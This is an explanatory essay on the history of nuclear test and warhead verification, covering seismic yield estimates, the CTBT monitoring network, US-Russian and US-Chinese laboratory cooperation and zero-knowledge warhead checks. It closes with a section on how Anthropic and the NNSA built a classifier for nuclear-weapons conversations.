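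In March 1960 Soviet engineers set off 660 tons of TNT underground in Kyrgyzstan, and the Soviet delegation reported that it shook the ground as strongly as five kilotons would in Nevada. Albert Latter, who helped develop the cavity theory, refused to accept the claim because the delegation did not share the evidence for it. Richards and Zavales calculate that the claim was correct, since both explosions would have a magnitude of about 4.5. The Soviet report was an early hint that rock in Soviet Central Asia carries seismic waves much better than rock in Nevada does, and it could have prevented a good deal of later trouble.

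The failure in Geneva led the US Defense Department to increase its funding for seismology more than thirtyfold and pay for about 125 standardized stations around the world. The stations' earthquake records also helped establish the theory of plate tectonics. By the end of the 1960s, seismologists could monitor tests as well as the US government had wanted in 1963, without the network that the experts had designed.

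### One magnitude, two yields

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. Seismic stations all over the world can detect an explosion that large, so the problem became measuring its yield.

Seismologists use a formula of the same kind as the rival ones of 1959, m = a + b log Y, and rearrange it to find the yield:

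Y = 10^((m − a) ÷ b)

The constants a and b depend on the test site. *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions* (Khalturin, Rautian and Richards, 1998) gives published values for Nevada and for the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. These values apply to well-contained explosions in hard rock or below the water table.

| Test site | a | b | Yield at magnitude 6.1 | Magnitude of a 150-kiloton test |
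|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | 3.92 | 0.81 | about 490 kilotons | 5.68 |
| Semipalatinsk | 4.45 | 0.75 | about 160 kilotons | 6.08 |

At magnitude 6.1, the Nevada formula gives (6.1 − 3.92) ÷ 0.81 = 2.69, and 10 to that power is a yield of about 490 kilotons. The Semipalatinsk formula gives (6.1 − 4.45) ÷ 0.75 = 2.2, or about 160 kilotons. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to a Soviet test at the legal limit of 150 kilotons would therefore estimate about 470 kilotons and wrongly conclude that the test was more than three times the limit.

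The cause is in the upper mantle, the layer beneath the Earth's crust. This layer is unusually hot under Nevada and absorbs much of a P-wave's energy, while the older, cooler rock under Kazakhstan absorbs less.

Even 160 kilotons is over the limit, but a small error in the magnitude could account for the excess. If the true magnitude were 6.05 instead of 6.1, the yield would be 136 kilotons. Sykes, a seismologist at Columbia University, derived slightly different constants for the Soviet site, 4.48 and 0.79, from yields that the Soviet Union later published. With those constants, a magnitude of 6.1 gives about 112 kilotons. Because nobody can predict a bomb's yield exactly, the two governments had allowed for one or two slight, unintended breaches a year.

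### The charge of cheating

American officials knew that the yield formula based on Nevada tests could be misleading elsewhere. In 1965 the United States had tested an 80-kiloton device called Longshot on an Alaskan island, and the formula had put its yield at 300 kilotons. The government therefore corrected its estimates of Soviet tests. The argument was about how large the correction should be, and the constants used to calculate it were secret.

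If the correction was too small, Soviet tests would seem to break the treaty. The Reagan administration concluded that some tests "likely" had broken it. According to the University of Alaska Geophysical Institute's *Nuclear test detection*, the administration declined in 1982 to resume talks on a complete ban, citing problems with verification and the suspected breaches. Sykes disputed the charge, and in *The Yields of Soviet Strategic Weapons* (1987) he argued that American estimates had generally been too high.

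The treaty's negotiators had foreseen the problem. Under the protocol, each country would give the other the yields of two tests at every geologically distinct site, so that both could work out the right constants. But they would exchange this data only on ratification, and some senators hesitated to ratify because they doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests well enough. The delay kept back the data that would have reduced their doubt. The governments did not exchange it until June 1988, more than twelve years after the limit took effect.

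Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, argue that opponents of a test ban exaggerated the uncertainty in order to keep testing. Paine was not neutral, since he worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group that campaigned for a ban. Still, the administration openly said that further limits on testing were against American interests. Their technical conclusion is easier to check than their account of motives. With the best correction, a few Soviet tests still appear to exceed 150 kilotons, but all of them fall within the scatter expected if none had.

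### Measurements inside both countries

In May 1986 the NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to place American seismographs around Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet test site. American university scientists had the first one running in July. No government had managed to arrange this, and Americans had never before operated instruments close to the site.

The stations recorded background noise and how well seismic waves traveled through the local rock, which was the property in dispute. They never measured the yield of a Soviet bomb, because the Soviet Union had stopped testing in August 1985, and when it resumed in February 1987 its officials had the instruments switched off during tests. In September 1987 the scientists also recorded three chemical explosions. Two nine-ton charges produced magnitudes of about 3.1, while a 20-ton charge reached only 2.7 because it blew out of the ground.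 Magnitude therefore depends on how well the rock confines a blast as well as on the size of the charge.

Soviet scientists made similar measurements in the United States. In spring 1988, from Deep Springs, California, they detected a conventional blast 130 miles away in Nevada (Los Angeles Times, *U.S., Soviet Scientists Call Blast Tests a Success*). The bigger achievement of these visits was probably political, because a private group had shown that Soviet officials would accept foreign instruments after decades of treating them as a cover for spying.

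The American and Soviet governments supplied the missing calibration in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. Soviet specialists measured a nuclear explosion in Nevada, and four weeks later, on 14 September, American specialists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk. The Reagan administration distrusted seismology and preferred a method called CORRTEX, in which technicians lower a cable into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, faster for a bigger bomb, and electrical pulses show how fast it shortens.

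Seismologists around the world recorded the same two explosions. Once they know a test's magnitude m and yield Y, they can calculate a for a given value of b, because a = m − b log Y. This calibration reduced the uncertainty in yield estimates made from outside the Soviet Union from a factor of about 1.5 in either direction to about 1.3. Around a limit of 150 kilotons, that narrows the range from roughly 100–225 kilotons to 115–195.

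One calibration does not cover a whole test site, however. Ringdal and Marshall (1989) analyzed 96 explosions at Shagan River, the part of the Semipalatinsk site where the largest tests took place. They found that P-wave magnitudes differed by about 0.15 units between the southwest and northeast of Shagan River for explosions that were equally strong when measured with another type of wave. With the constants above, that difference changes the estimated yield by nearly 60 percent.

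The two governments completed new verification rules in 1990 that allowed measurements at each other's test sites, and the Senate unanimously approved the 1974 treaty that September. The exchange had helped to remove an accusation, but some officials still had the same reason for making it. The George H. W. Bush administration told the Senate that it wanted a period of experience with the treaty before considering any tighter limit.

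### The Group of Scientific Experts

Two rivals can verify a treaty with their own instruments, but a worldwide ban needed a network that countries without spy satellites or seismic arrays could also trust. On 22 July 1976, the disarmament conference in Geneva followed a Swedish proposal and set up a Group of Scientific Experts to design one. Governments appointed the members, but the Group had no power to negotiate a treaty, so it could keep working when the political talks stopped, as they did in 1980. By August 1991 it had reached its 32nd session, according to a progress report to the Conference on Disarmament (1991).

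The Group tested its designs in three global trials:

- In 1984 stations exchanged short lists of measurements, such as when a wave arrived and how strong it was. Messages of this kind were small enough for the telecommunications of the time, but a recipient had to trust whoever had read the seismogram.
- In 1991 they exchanged *waveforms*, the full records of ground movement, so scientists in another country could repeat the analysis. The Soviet Union had proposed this in August 1986, soon after the first American seismograph went into operation in Kazakhstan.
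- The third trial began full-scale operation on 1 January 1995 and tested a permanent system with continuous data and an international center to process it.

By sharing waveforms, the Group dealt with part of the problem that had wrecked the 1959 meeting. Scientists could still disagree about which readings to exclude, but they all had the readings and could see what difference each exclusion made.

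Diplomats negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) while the third trial was running, so the system they were discussing already existed in prototype. India blocked consensus on the text in Geneva, so supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it in September 1996. *The GSETT-3 Experiment and the Prototype International Data Center* (North and Stead) describes how the trial continued until 20 February 2000, when a data center in Vienna took over its work.

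It is hard to judge how much the Group contributed to the treaty, because the end of the Cold War had changed what governments wanted. Its effect on the monitoring system is much clearer, since the treaty's seismic network followed the Group's design. Ringdal (1996) attributed seismology's lead over the other monitoring technologies largely to the Group's work.

### The International Monitoring System

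The treaty's organization, the CTBTO, started in March 1997 with nine staff. Its network, the International Monitoring System, is to have 337 stations and laboratories, and more than 300 are now in place.

| Type | Planned number | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic stations | 50 | Ground movement, reported continuously |
| Auxiliary seismic stations | 120 | Ground movement, reported on request |
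| Infrasound stations | 60 | Very low-pitched sound in the air |
| Hydroacoustic stations | 11 | Sound in the oceans |
| Radionuclide stations | 80 | Radioactive particles and, at half of them, radioactive gas |
| Laboratories | 16 | Radioactivity in samples from the stations |

The 170 seismic stations happen to match the number that diplomats were discussing in Geneva in 1960. Their modern instruments detect much smaller events than anyone expected then.

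In *Less testing was a choice. So is the future*, CTBTO head Floyd (2026) puts the system's detection threshold at 500 tons of TNT, about 3 percent of the Hiroshima yield. Richards and Zavales give a threshold of about magnitude 3.25 for Eurasia and North America. With the Semipalatinsk constants, this corresponds to a well-coupled explosion of roughly 25 tons, though the formula is less reliable for tests that small. A government could set off a larger explosion undetected by hiding it in a cavity.

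Miners also set off huge amounts of explosives, and in the early 1990s some experts feared that their blasts would overwhelm the network. Khalturin and colleagues found about a hundred times fewer detectable blasts than expected from the total quantity of explosives. Mining companies usually fire many small charges in quick succession, which breaks rock efficiently and shakes the ground much less than a single large explosion.

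### North Korea's six tests

North Korea has conducted the only declared nuclear tests since 1998. The system detected all six, even the first, in 2006, when the network was far from complete and the yield was probably less than a kiloton.

Seismic waves show that something exploded, but not that the explosion was nuclear. To establish that, analysts look for radioactive xenon, a gas that can leak out through rock. A station in northern Canada detected traces about two weeks after North Korea's 2006 test, and one in Japan did so 55 days after the February 2013 test. No station detected any after the 2009 test. A well-sealed test can therefore leave the organization with strong evidence of an explosion but no physical proof that it was nuclear. The lack of proof hardly mattered for these tests, because North Korea announced them.

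Yield is still hard to estimate, as it was in the 1980s, because outsiders have no test of known yield at the site to calibrate against. North Korea's largest test, in September 2017, had a magnitude of about 6.1, and published estimates of its yield run from about 100 to more than 300 kilotons. Patton and Randall (2014), in *On the Transportability of Ms Versus Yield Relationships*, found that a surface-wave formula from Nevada gives yields for North Korean tests about twice as high as those from P-waves.

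### Who gets the data, and who decides

Stations send their records to the data center in Vienna, which combines them into lists of events. Every country that has signed the treaty can receive both the lists and the raw records, so a small country with a few seismologists can check a great power's claim about a test. A sizable explosion also sends waves across borders without the tester's consent. Anyone trying to detect large AI training runs would have no comparable signal.

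Governments, not the Vienna staff, judge whether a country has broken the treaty. Once the treaty is in force, any member can request an on-site inspection, which needs 30 votes in the 51-member Executive Council. The Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the comprehensive test ban treaty ctbt* (2026) describes the council, whose members come from different regions. The voting rule settled the argument left over from 1958, because an inspection is neither automatic nor subject to one country's veto.

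The treaty is not in force, however. According to *UN chief says nuclear tests 'shatter trust,' wants global test ban* (Gungor, 2026), 188 countries had signed it and 179 had ratified it by August 2026. It cannot take effect until all 44 countries it names have ratified it, and nine ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Russia ratified but withdrew its ratification in 2023. The monitoring system has therefore run provisionally for a quarter of a century, and nobody can use the treaty's right of inspection.

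### Tests too small to detect

The treaty bans every nuclear explosion but does not define how small an explosion can be. The United States interprets the ban as *zero yield*, which rules out any self-sustaining chain reaction. Since 2019 it has publicly raised concerns about Russian and Chinese activities. In late 2025 President Trump accused both countries of testing and said he had told the Defense Department to start tests "on an equal basis". Both countries deny the accusation, and a Russian deputy foreign minister said that Russia would resume testing only if the United States did so first, according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning to US* (2026).

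The monitoring system cannot settle this argument. Khalturin and colleagues estimated the highest magnitude that an explosion in hard rock can have as 2.45 + 0.73 log Y, where Y is the yield in tons. A one-ton explosion would reach 2.45 at most, and nothing below about 12 tons would reach the threshold of 3.25. The experiments in dispute may release the energy of only a few kilograms of TNT. Floyd has good reason to say that everyone would know about a test of a new weapon at anything near its full yield, but the monitoring system could miss a much smaller experiment.

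Such experiments are probably less useful for developing new weapons than for checking old ones, though specialists disagree about how much a country could learn from them. Instruments placed beside the experiment, as in 1988, could reveal far more than a distant seismograph. Russia, China and the United States could agree to allow such instruments without the treaty. Under the treaty, the United States could demand an inspection of a Russian or Chinese test site, but only after it and the other eight countries had ratified.

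## Weapons laboratories working with their rivals

The American and Soviet specialists who measured each other's nuclear explosions in 1988 came from weapons laboratories. Unlike most of the scientists at Pugwash, they knew how to build their countries' bombs and could be imprisoned for sharing that knowledge with foreigners. Siegfried Hecker, then the director of Los Alamos, said in a later interview with the laboratory that he learned from the experiment that nuclear science would turn out well only with cooperation.

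### How the exchanges began

The Arms Control Association's *The Era of U.S.-Russian Nuclear Cooperation* recounts that the Soviet collapse put at risk thousands of nuclear weapons and enough material to make tens of thousands more. Hecker wanted to send American weapons scientists to talk to the people in charge of the material, and the energy secretary, James Watkins, agreed in early December 1991. According to Physics Today's *Doomed to Cooperate*, Russian laboratory directors were visiting Los Alamos and Livermore by February 1992, and Hecker and the head of Livermore were visiting Sarov and Snezhinsk, the closed cities where Russia designs its nuclear weapons.

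The laboratories started with basic physics. Russian scientists were very good at using explosives to create extreme magnetic fields, so they entered the first joint experiments as equals rather than recipients of aid. The work also let both sides learn who was competent and kept promises before anyone asked about plutonium stores.

### Guarding and counting nuclear material

The most urgent joint work was on the protection, control and accounting of nuclear material. Protection means fences, guards and alarms. Control limits who can handle the material, and accounting establishes how much there is. The Soviet Union had relied mainly on guards, closed cities and fear of the secret police. These measures worked better against outsiders than against employees.

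Accountants look for theft by comparing what a plant should hold with what it does hold:

missing material = (starting stock + receipts) − (shipments + final stock)

A plant that starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 100 and ships 90 should have 510 left. If staff measure only 507, someone may have stolen the other three kilograms, they may be stuck in the pipes, or the measurement may be off by 0.6 percent. At a plant with ten times as much plutonium, the same percentage error would be 30 kilograms, and the IAEA assumes that eight are enough for a bomb.

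In 1992, an engineer at the Luch institute in Podolsk stole highly enriched uranium from his plant. The plant accepted a loss of about 3 percent in processing, so he took small amounts that stayed within that allowance. He had about 1.5 kilograms when police caught him by chance.

Starting in 1994, American laboratories signed contracts directly with Russian institutes for specific jobs, such as installing radiation detectors at the exits or measuring what was in old containers. Russian specialists did most of the work. This suited the security services, who did not want Americans inside the buildings, and it left Russia with people who knew how to maintain the equipment.

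US congressional auditors reported in February 2001 that, after seven years, new systems fully or partly protected about a third of the weapons-usable material that the Energy Department considered at risk, or 192 of roughly 603 metric tons. Russia still kept Americans out of many of the other buildings, and both governments had added layers of approval that slowed the scientists.

A smaller project in Kazakhstan shows more clearly what exchanging secrets could achieve. The Soviet Union left plutonium in tunnels at Semipalatinsk after weapons experiments. When Hecker visited in 1998, scavengers were digging up the site for scrap metal. Only the Russians knew which tunnels contained plutonium and in what form, and they agreed to share this information with the Americans and Kazakhs. Harrell and Hoffman's *Plutonium Mountain* (2013) describes how the three countries spent 17 years and $150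 million sealing in enough material for a dozen or more bombs.

*Epilogue* (Hecker, 2023) makes much larger claims for the whole effort, namely that the Russian complex had no disaster, lost little material or know-how, and had no weapon stolen or sold.

Hecker led the cooperation, so he has a reason to think well of it. Nobody knows how many thefts would have happened without it, and Russian guards and managers also deserve some of the credit. There is better evidence that the cooperation produced particular results, such as a sealed tunnel or a working detector, than that it prevented a catastrophe.

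The dispute over Ukraine ended the cooperation. At the end of 2014, Russia told the United States that it would no longer accept American help in securing Russian nuclear material.

### Paying weapons scientists to do something else

Better physical security does not stop weapons scientists from sharing what they know. In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow, which paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research. Teams proposed projects, on vaccines or radioactive waste for example, and the member governments chose which to fund. The center paid the scientists directly so that their institutes could not keep the money.

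WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's Greatest Advocates* counts over 2,700 projects and more than $850 million in grants from the International Science and Technology Center over 17 years, or about $315,000 per project. In August 2010 President Dmitri Medvedev announced that Russia would withdraw from the center, which later moved to Kazakhstan.

The few scientists who go to work for hostile governments are unlikely to announce it, so it is hard to observe whether such grants keep others from going. For *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, Ball and Gerber (2005) surveyed 602 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 Russian institutes, half of whom had received Western grants. The main question was whether they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq.

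About a fifth said they would. The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a summary of a lecture by Ball, puts the figure at 12 percent among those with a Western grant and 25 percent among the rest. Scientists who had done weapons-related research were no more or less willing than their colleagues.

Ball concluded that "the programs work", but selection is a problem here too. A scientist with friends in the West is more likely to hear about a Western grant and perhaps less likely to want to move to North Korea. Rejected applicants would be the best comparison group, but they made up only 12 percent of the sample, about 72 people, and the lecture summary combines them with people who never applied.

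People with Russian grants were not less willing to leave, according to a conference paper with the same title as the lecture. This counts against a simple version of this objection, because if grants merely identified good scientists with good prospects at home, Russian grants should have shown the same effect as Western ones. The result suggests that something about Western grants in particular made the difference, though it could be the contacts or the larger sums of money.

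A more serious gap in the sample arose because Russia's atomic energy ministry refused to let the researchers into its institutes, so the survey missed the people who knew most about nuclear weapons. The ISTC program paid for the study, and Ball worked at Livermore, one of the American weapons laboratories. These ties don't make the numbers wrong, but an independent repeat of the survey would have been valuable.

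Even a real fall from 25 to 12 percent would leave many scientists willing to consider such jobs. The US National Academies pointed out that one or two people like Klaus Fuchs could do great damage, and that the ISTC could not by itself prevent determined espionage. However, scientists who said in a survey that they would consider a job would not necessarily take one.

### What the auditors found

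American auditors examined a similar program at the Energy Department, the Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, which paired weapons institutes with American companies. The department said the program had supported more than 16,770 scientists and created 2,790 long-term private jobs. In *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, Robinson (2008) told Congress that the department had overstated both figures.

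The auditors obtained complete payment records for 97 projects. Of the 6,453 people paid, 3,472, or 54 percent, claimed no experience with weapons of mass destruction. The auditors also found 972 who were born in 1970 or later, too young to have done much for the Soviet programs. The department's rules required at least 60 percent of the people on each project to have Soviet-era weapons experience, and 58 of the 97 projects fell short.

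The Americans could not easily check who was taking part. Laboratory officials said that Russian law prohibited them from asking participants about their backgrounds, so they relied on personal knowledge and hearsay. The list of participants could also change after approval. One project proposed 27 people and ended up paying 152. The department also accepted the number of jobs that companies and institutes reported without verifying it.

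Officials at ten institutes told the auditors that the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists. A program meant to draw people out of weapons institutes may therefore have helped keep the institutes going. The Arms Control Association's *GAO Report Chides Energy Department Program* reports that some lawmakers were also worried because some of the institutes supplied expertise for the Iranian power plant at Bushehr.

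Paying younger scientists has some justification. Parrish and Robinson (2000) found that expertise was leaking more through the training of foreign students at institutes in the former Soviet Union and less through emigration. In July 1998 Russia closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St. Petersburg on security grounds. A young lecturer without Soviet-era experience could teach such a course. But the Energy Department had not made this argument or said how much risk younger scientists posed.

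These findings do not apply directly to the ISTC. The auditors praised the State Department, which handled American support for the center, for having a plan to stop paying institutes that could support themselves. The Energy Department was funding 35 projects at 17 institutes that the State Department considered self-supporting. By then, a senior Russian official thought the Energy Department's program was no longer relevant, because Russia's economy had recovered.

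### Why safety technology is hard to hand over

In 2000 a Russian engineer told a workshop in Sarov that nuclear weapons stink when technicians take them apart. CISAC's *U.S.-Russian teamwork kept nuclear weapons safe* confirms that they can smell like rotten eggs. Technicians who have dismantled many weapons may know which smells are normal, but they are unlikely to have written this down.

A government may want its rival's weapons to be safe from accidents and theft, since an accidental launch would hurt both sides. Jeffrey Ding's *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) argues that whether it can help depends on how much of this tacit knowledge the safety technology requires. A general description may be enough for a simple technology, but for a complex one, the rival's engineers have to work with people who have used it, and the two groups must know each other well enough to judge what they can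 safely say.

His main example is the *permissive action link*, a lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from working without a code. The early locks were simple, and in December 1962 a Pentagon official described the idea in a public speech that he meant the Soviet government to hear. Later locks sit deep inside the weapon, so explaining why a thief cannot bypass one also reveals how the weapon works.

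| Country receiving help | Contact between weapons specialists | What the United States shared |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, early 1960s | Very little | The general idea of a simple lock |
| Russia, 1990s | Frequent, between laboratories | Methods for securing warheads and material |
| China, 1990s | New and soon interrupted | Basic material security, but not advanced locks |
| Pakistan, after 2001 | Little | Equipment and training, but not advanced locks |

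The cases fit Ding's argument, but there are only four, and contact tends to grow when political relations improve. Americans and Russians met often in the 1990s partly because their governments had stopped treating each other as enemies, which would also have made those governments more willing to share. Pakistani officers feared that an American lock might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons. More meetings between engineers might have reduced that fear, but the fear may also be why they didn't meet more often.

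The Russian case is the most convincing because the order of the steps is clear. The laboratories first did joint physics, then secured material, and later discussed dismantling warheads. It seems more likely that the early contacts made the later ones possible than that politics alone determined the order. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws a similar lesson from the locks, though it suggests that incident reporting may be safer to share than technical help.

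### The American and Chinese laboratories

*The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998) describes how the State Department's Robert Einhorn asked the Energy Department in July 1994 to set up scientific contacts with China's nuclear laboratories. Prindle managed China programs at Sandia, the American laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of nuclear weapons. The Russian program was the obvious precedent, but China had not collapsed and did not need American salaries for its scientists. The two sides worked on verifying arms control and securing nuclear material. In 1998 they set up a joint demonstration of equipment for protecting and accounting for nuclear material at a nuclear institute in Beijing.

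The program ended within a year. In May 1999, a U.S. House committee led by Christopher Cox published a report that accused China of stealing design information on seven American nuclear warheads and using scientific exchanges to collect secrets. Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) reports that the government canceled the laboratory program in the aftermath.

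The charge against the exchanges was plausible in general. A visiting scientist can learn from the questions a host refuses to answer, and Chinese intelligence was known for collecting small pieces of information from many people. Everyone who set up the program knew of the risk.

Marco Di Capua's *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* defends the program against the suggestion that contacts were uncontrolled, saying that elaborate controls were in place from the beginning. It appeared in a collection by Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues that disputed the Cox Report's claims about China's military plans, missiles and warheads. The existence of controls does not prove that nothing leaked, however, and people who ran or supported the exchanges had an interest in defending their own work.

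Dates provide a better test. The most serious theft in the Cox Report concerned the W-88, an advanced warhead for submarine missiles, and the committee placed it between 1984 and 1992. The laboratory program did not exist then, so it cannot have been the source. The report also alleged a theft in the mid-1990s, but gave the public little information to judge it by.

American intelligence agencies concluded in April 1999 that China had obtained classified weapons information by espionage and that this had probably accelerated its work. But China had also used publications, conferences, contacts with foreign scientists and its own research, and the agencies could not determine how much each had contributed. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) disputes that theft was the main reason China's program succeeded.

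China may well have spied successfully on American laboratories with little help from the exchange program. Canceling the program stopped the work on material security but did not close the routes through which the most important secrets had probably leaked.

Contacts resumed slowly. The two governments opened a training center for nuclear security outside Beijing in 2016, and *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes joint work from 2014 to 2020, including on protection against nuclear terrorism. Official engagement has since broken down again. NTI (2026) reports that private experts from both countries met at the center in July 2026. The meeting maintains some of the relationships, but it does not involve specialists working together on the same equipment.

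### Checking a warhead without seeing inside

Rival laboratories can install fences and detectors without discussing weapon designs, but they have to address the subject if a treaty requires a country to dismantle warheads, because an inspector must confirm that the object in the container is a real warhead. New START left this problem unsolved. Its inspectors counted objects under covers and used radiation detectors only to show that an object was not nuclear.

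Measuring a warhead's radiation directly reveals too much about the weapon. In 1989 American scientists placed a detector near a nuclear cruise missile on a Soviet warship in the Black Sea. The detector picked up gamma rays from uranium and plutonium, and the energies of those rays held clues about the warhead's composition. Under the NPT, an inspector from a country without nuclear weapons must not learn such things.

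An *information barrier* is one way around this. The UK government describes it as a device that processes data from a detector. The device keeps the full measurement hidden and shows the inspector only a simple result, such as a green light if the object contains plutonium suitable for weapons and a red light if it does not.

Britain and Norway began a joint project in 2007 on verifying the dismantlement of nuclear warheads. Hoibraten (2011) calls it the first such project between a nuclear and a non-nuclear state. They swapped roles for the main exercise, so Norway played the nuclear-armed host and Britain the inspector without nuclear weapons. This let Norwegians see why a host is so cautious, without anyone going near a real weapon.

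British inspectors visited the mock facilities in December 2008 to negotiate what they could see. They returned in June 2009 to follow a pretend warhead, with radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium, through dismantlement. UK-Norway Initiative (2010) reports that the teams tested two prototypes of a barrier they had designed together, the first such test in the field.

Joint design helps, but the host still fears that the box will leak secrets through a hidden memory or transmitter, and the inspector still fears that the host has programmed it to show a green light whatever it measures. The inspector would like to take the box home afterwards to examine it, but the host cannot allow this because the box has held secret data.

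The two sides can reduce this problem by building several identical boxes. The inspector picks one at random for the measurement and takes others home unused to examine. If the host has rigged two of ten boxes, the inspector has a 20 percent chance of picking a rigged one for the measurement. If all ten are rigged, the inspector is certain to take a rigged one home, but might not recognize a well-hidden change in a chip.

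### The zero-knowledge method

In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to verify warheads without measuring anything secret. A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Cryptographers invented such proofs in the 1980s for digital information (Philippe, Barak and Glaser, 2015).

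In a simplified example, Alice has two closed cups, each containing 37 marbles. She wants to prove to Bob that the cups contain the same number without telling him what it is.

1. Alice secretly fills two bags with 63 marbles each, because 100 − 37 = 63.
2. Bob chooses which bag to empty into which cup.
3. Bob counts the marbles in both cups and finds 100 in each.

Bob would have found 100 whatever the original number was, so he does not learn it. Suppose instead that Alice is cheating and the cups contain 37 and 40. She could prepare bags of 63 and 60, but she does not know which bag Bob will add to which cup. Both totals are 100 if he chooses the way she hopes, and 97 and 103 if he does not. She has a 50 percent chance of escaping detection in one round and (½)⁵, or about 3 percent, in five. Glaser and Goldston (2015) give the inspector's confidence as 50 percent after one round and 95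 percent after five.

For warheads, neutrons replace the marbles. The inspector needs a *reference item*, which both sides accept as a real warhead, and a test item that the host says is identical. A machine fires neutrons through each item into an array of gel-filled detectors, where they create bubbles. More neutrons get through the thin or light parts of an item than through the thick or dense parts, so the bubbles would normally form a picture of its inside.

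The host prevents this by secretly putting bubbles in the detectors beforehand, with more in the detectors that will receive fewer neutrons. For a real warhead, every detector should end with the same total, which Glaser and Goldston set at 5,000. The other numbers in this example are invented.

| Detector | Bubbles at the start | Added by a real warhead | Total | Added by a fake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
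| A | 1,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| B | 3,500 | 1,500 | 5,000 | 2,300 | 5,800 |
| C | 2,200 | 2,800 | 5,000 | 2,800 | 5,000 |

The fake has too little material in front of detector B, so 800 extra neutrons get through. The inspector chooses at random which array goes behind which item, as Bob does with the bags. A host who prepares one array to match the fake therefore risks the inspector putting it behind the reference item.

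Real counts vary by chance, typically by about the square root of the total, which is 71 for 5,000, so an excess of 800 is far too large to be chance. But the variation could also leak information. If the host always put in exactly 3,500 bubbles, all the variation in detector B would come from the 1,500 neutrons, and an inspector who repeated the measurement could estimate the number of neutrons from the size of the variation. The host therefore lets the starting number vary by chance in the same way. The totals then vary as if all 5,000 bubbles had come from neutrons, whatever the warhead looks like.

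The original evidence came from computer simulations. Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging* describes a later laboratory experiment in which Sébastien Philippe and colleagues used neutrons to compare real objects, though not warheads, and could tell which ones matched. The approach also interests people who want to check AI computing without seeing a company's models.

### What remains unsolved

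In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston argue that information barriers make equipment complex and hard for both sides to trust. Bubble detectors avoid much of this difficulty because they need no electronics to record a neutron. But the inspector still has to know that the neutron source works as described and that nobody has tampered with the detectors' gel. The host has to guard every prepared array until the measurement, since anyone who counted the starting bubbles could subtract them from 5,000 and get the secret picture.

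The method also protects secrets only if the two items match. If an honest host places a warhead slightly crookedly, or if the two warheads have aged differently, some totals will differ from 5,000, and the differences will reveal something about the design. The host may then want wide tolerances, which would make cheating easier. A simple neutron picture also may not detect a fake that has the right shape and density but the wrong isotopes, such as ordinary uranium in place of highly enriched uranium. Researchers have proposed other beams and measurements to detect this.

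The reference item is probably the hardest problem, because the comparison shows only that two objects are alike. If the reference is a fake, the host can dismantle a hundred copies of it, pass every test and keep the real warheads. The best available solution is for the inspector to choose a reference at random from missiles on active duty, since a country that put fakes on many of them would weaken its own defense. If 5 of 100 missiles carried fakes, the inspector would have a 5 percent chance of choosing one. Both sides would then have to guard the chosen warhead for years. Each type of warhead would need its own reference, and a type kept only in storage would lack the guarantee that comes from choosing among missiles on active duty.

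Besides confirming that a warhead is genuine, inspectors have to follow it through dismantlement, in buildings where they cannot see everything, and make sure that nobody swaps it on the way. The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, a group of countries with and without nuclear weapons, worked through the whole process on paper. Its *Walkthrough Exercise Summary* concluded that tough challenges remain but that suitable technologies and procedures should make verification possible. These technologies and procedures would not find a warhead that a country had never declared.

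## Sharing safeguards against misuse without sharing the hazard

An AI company that wants to stop its model from helping with nuclear weapons must recognize dangerous questions, but the people who know best what makes a question dangerous work for governments and can't explain it. This resembles the warhead inspector's problem. Companies that sell custom DNA also can't share freely, because a full account of what their security checks miss would help an attacker. Both industries have recently tried to share defenses without revealing the facts behind them.

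### The nuclear-query classifier

A *classifier* is a program that sorts items into categories, as a spam filter does with email. On 21 August 2025, Axios reported in *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* that Anthropic had announced a classifier for conversations with its model Claude about nuclear subjects. The company built it with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons.

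The NNSA could not reveal classified weapons knowledge, and Anthropic could not hand over its users' conversations. Anthropic describes how they worked around this:

1. NNSA staff spent a year in a secure environment testing whether Claude would give dangerous help.
2. They then wrote a list of risk indicators, which are signs that a conversation concerns weapons development and not energy, medicine or policy. They kept the list at a level of classification that Anthropic's team could see.
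3. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
4. Starting from examples that the NNSA supplied, Anthropic generated artificial test prompts, some harmful and some harmless.
5. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the labels. Anthropic made corrections, and the two repeated the cycle.

FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 test prompts. The NNSA could judge each label without explaining the physics. Anthropic could still learn something from the corrections about where the danger lies, but the agency controlled how much, because it had chosen the indicators and examples.

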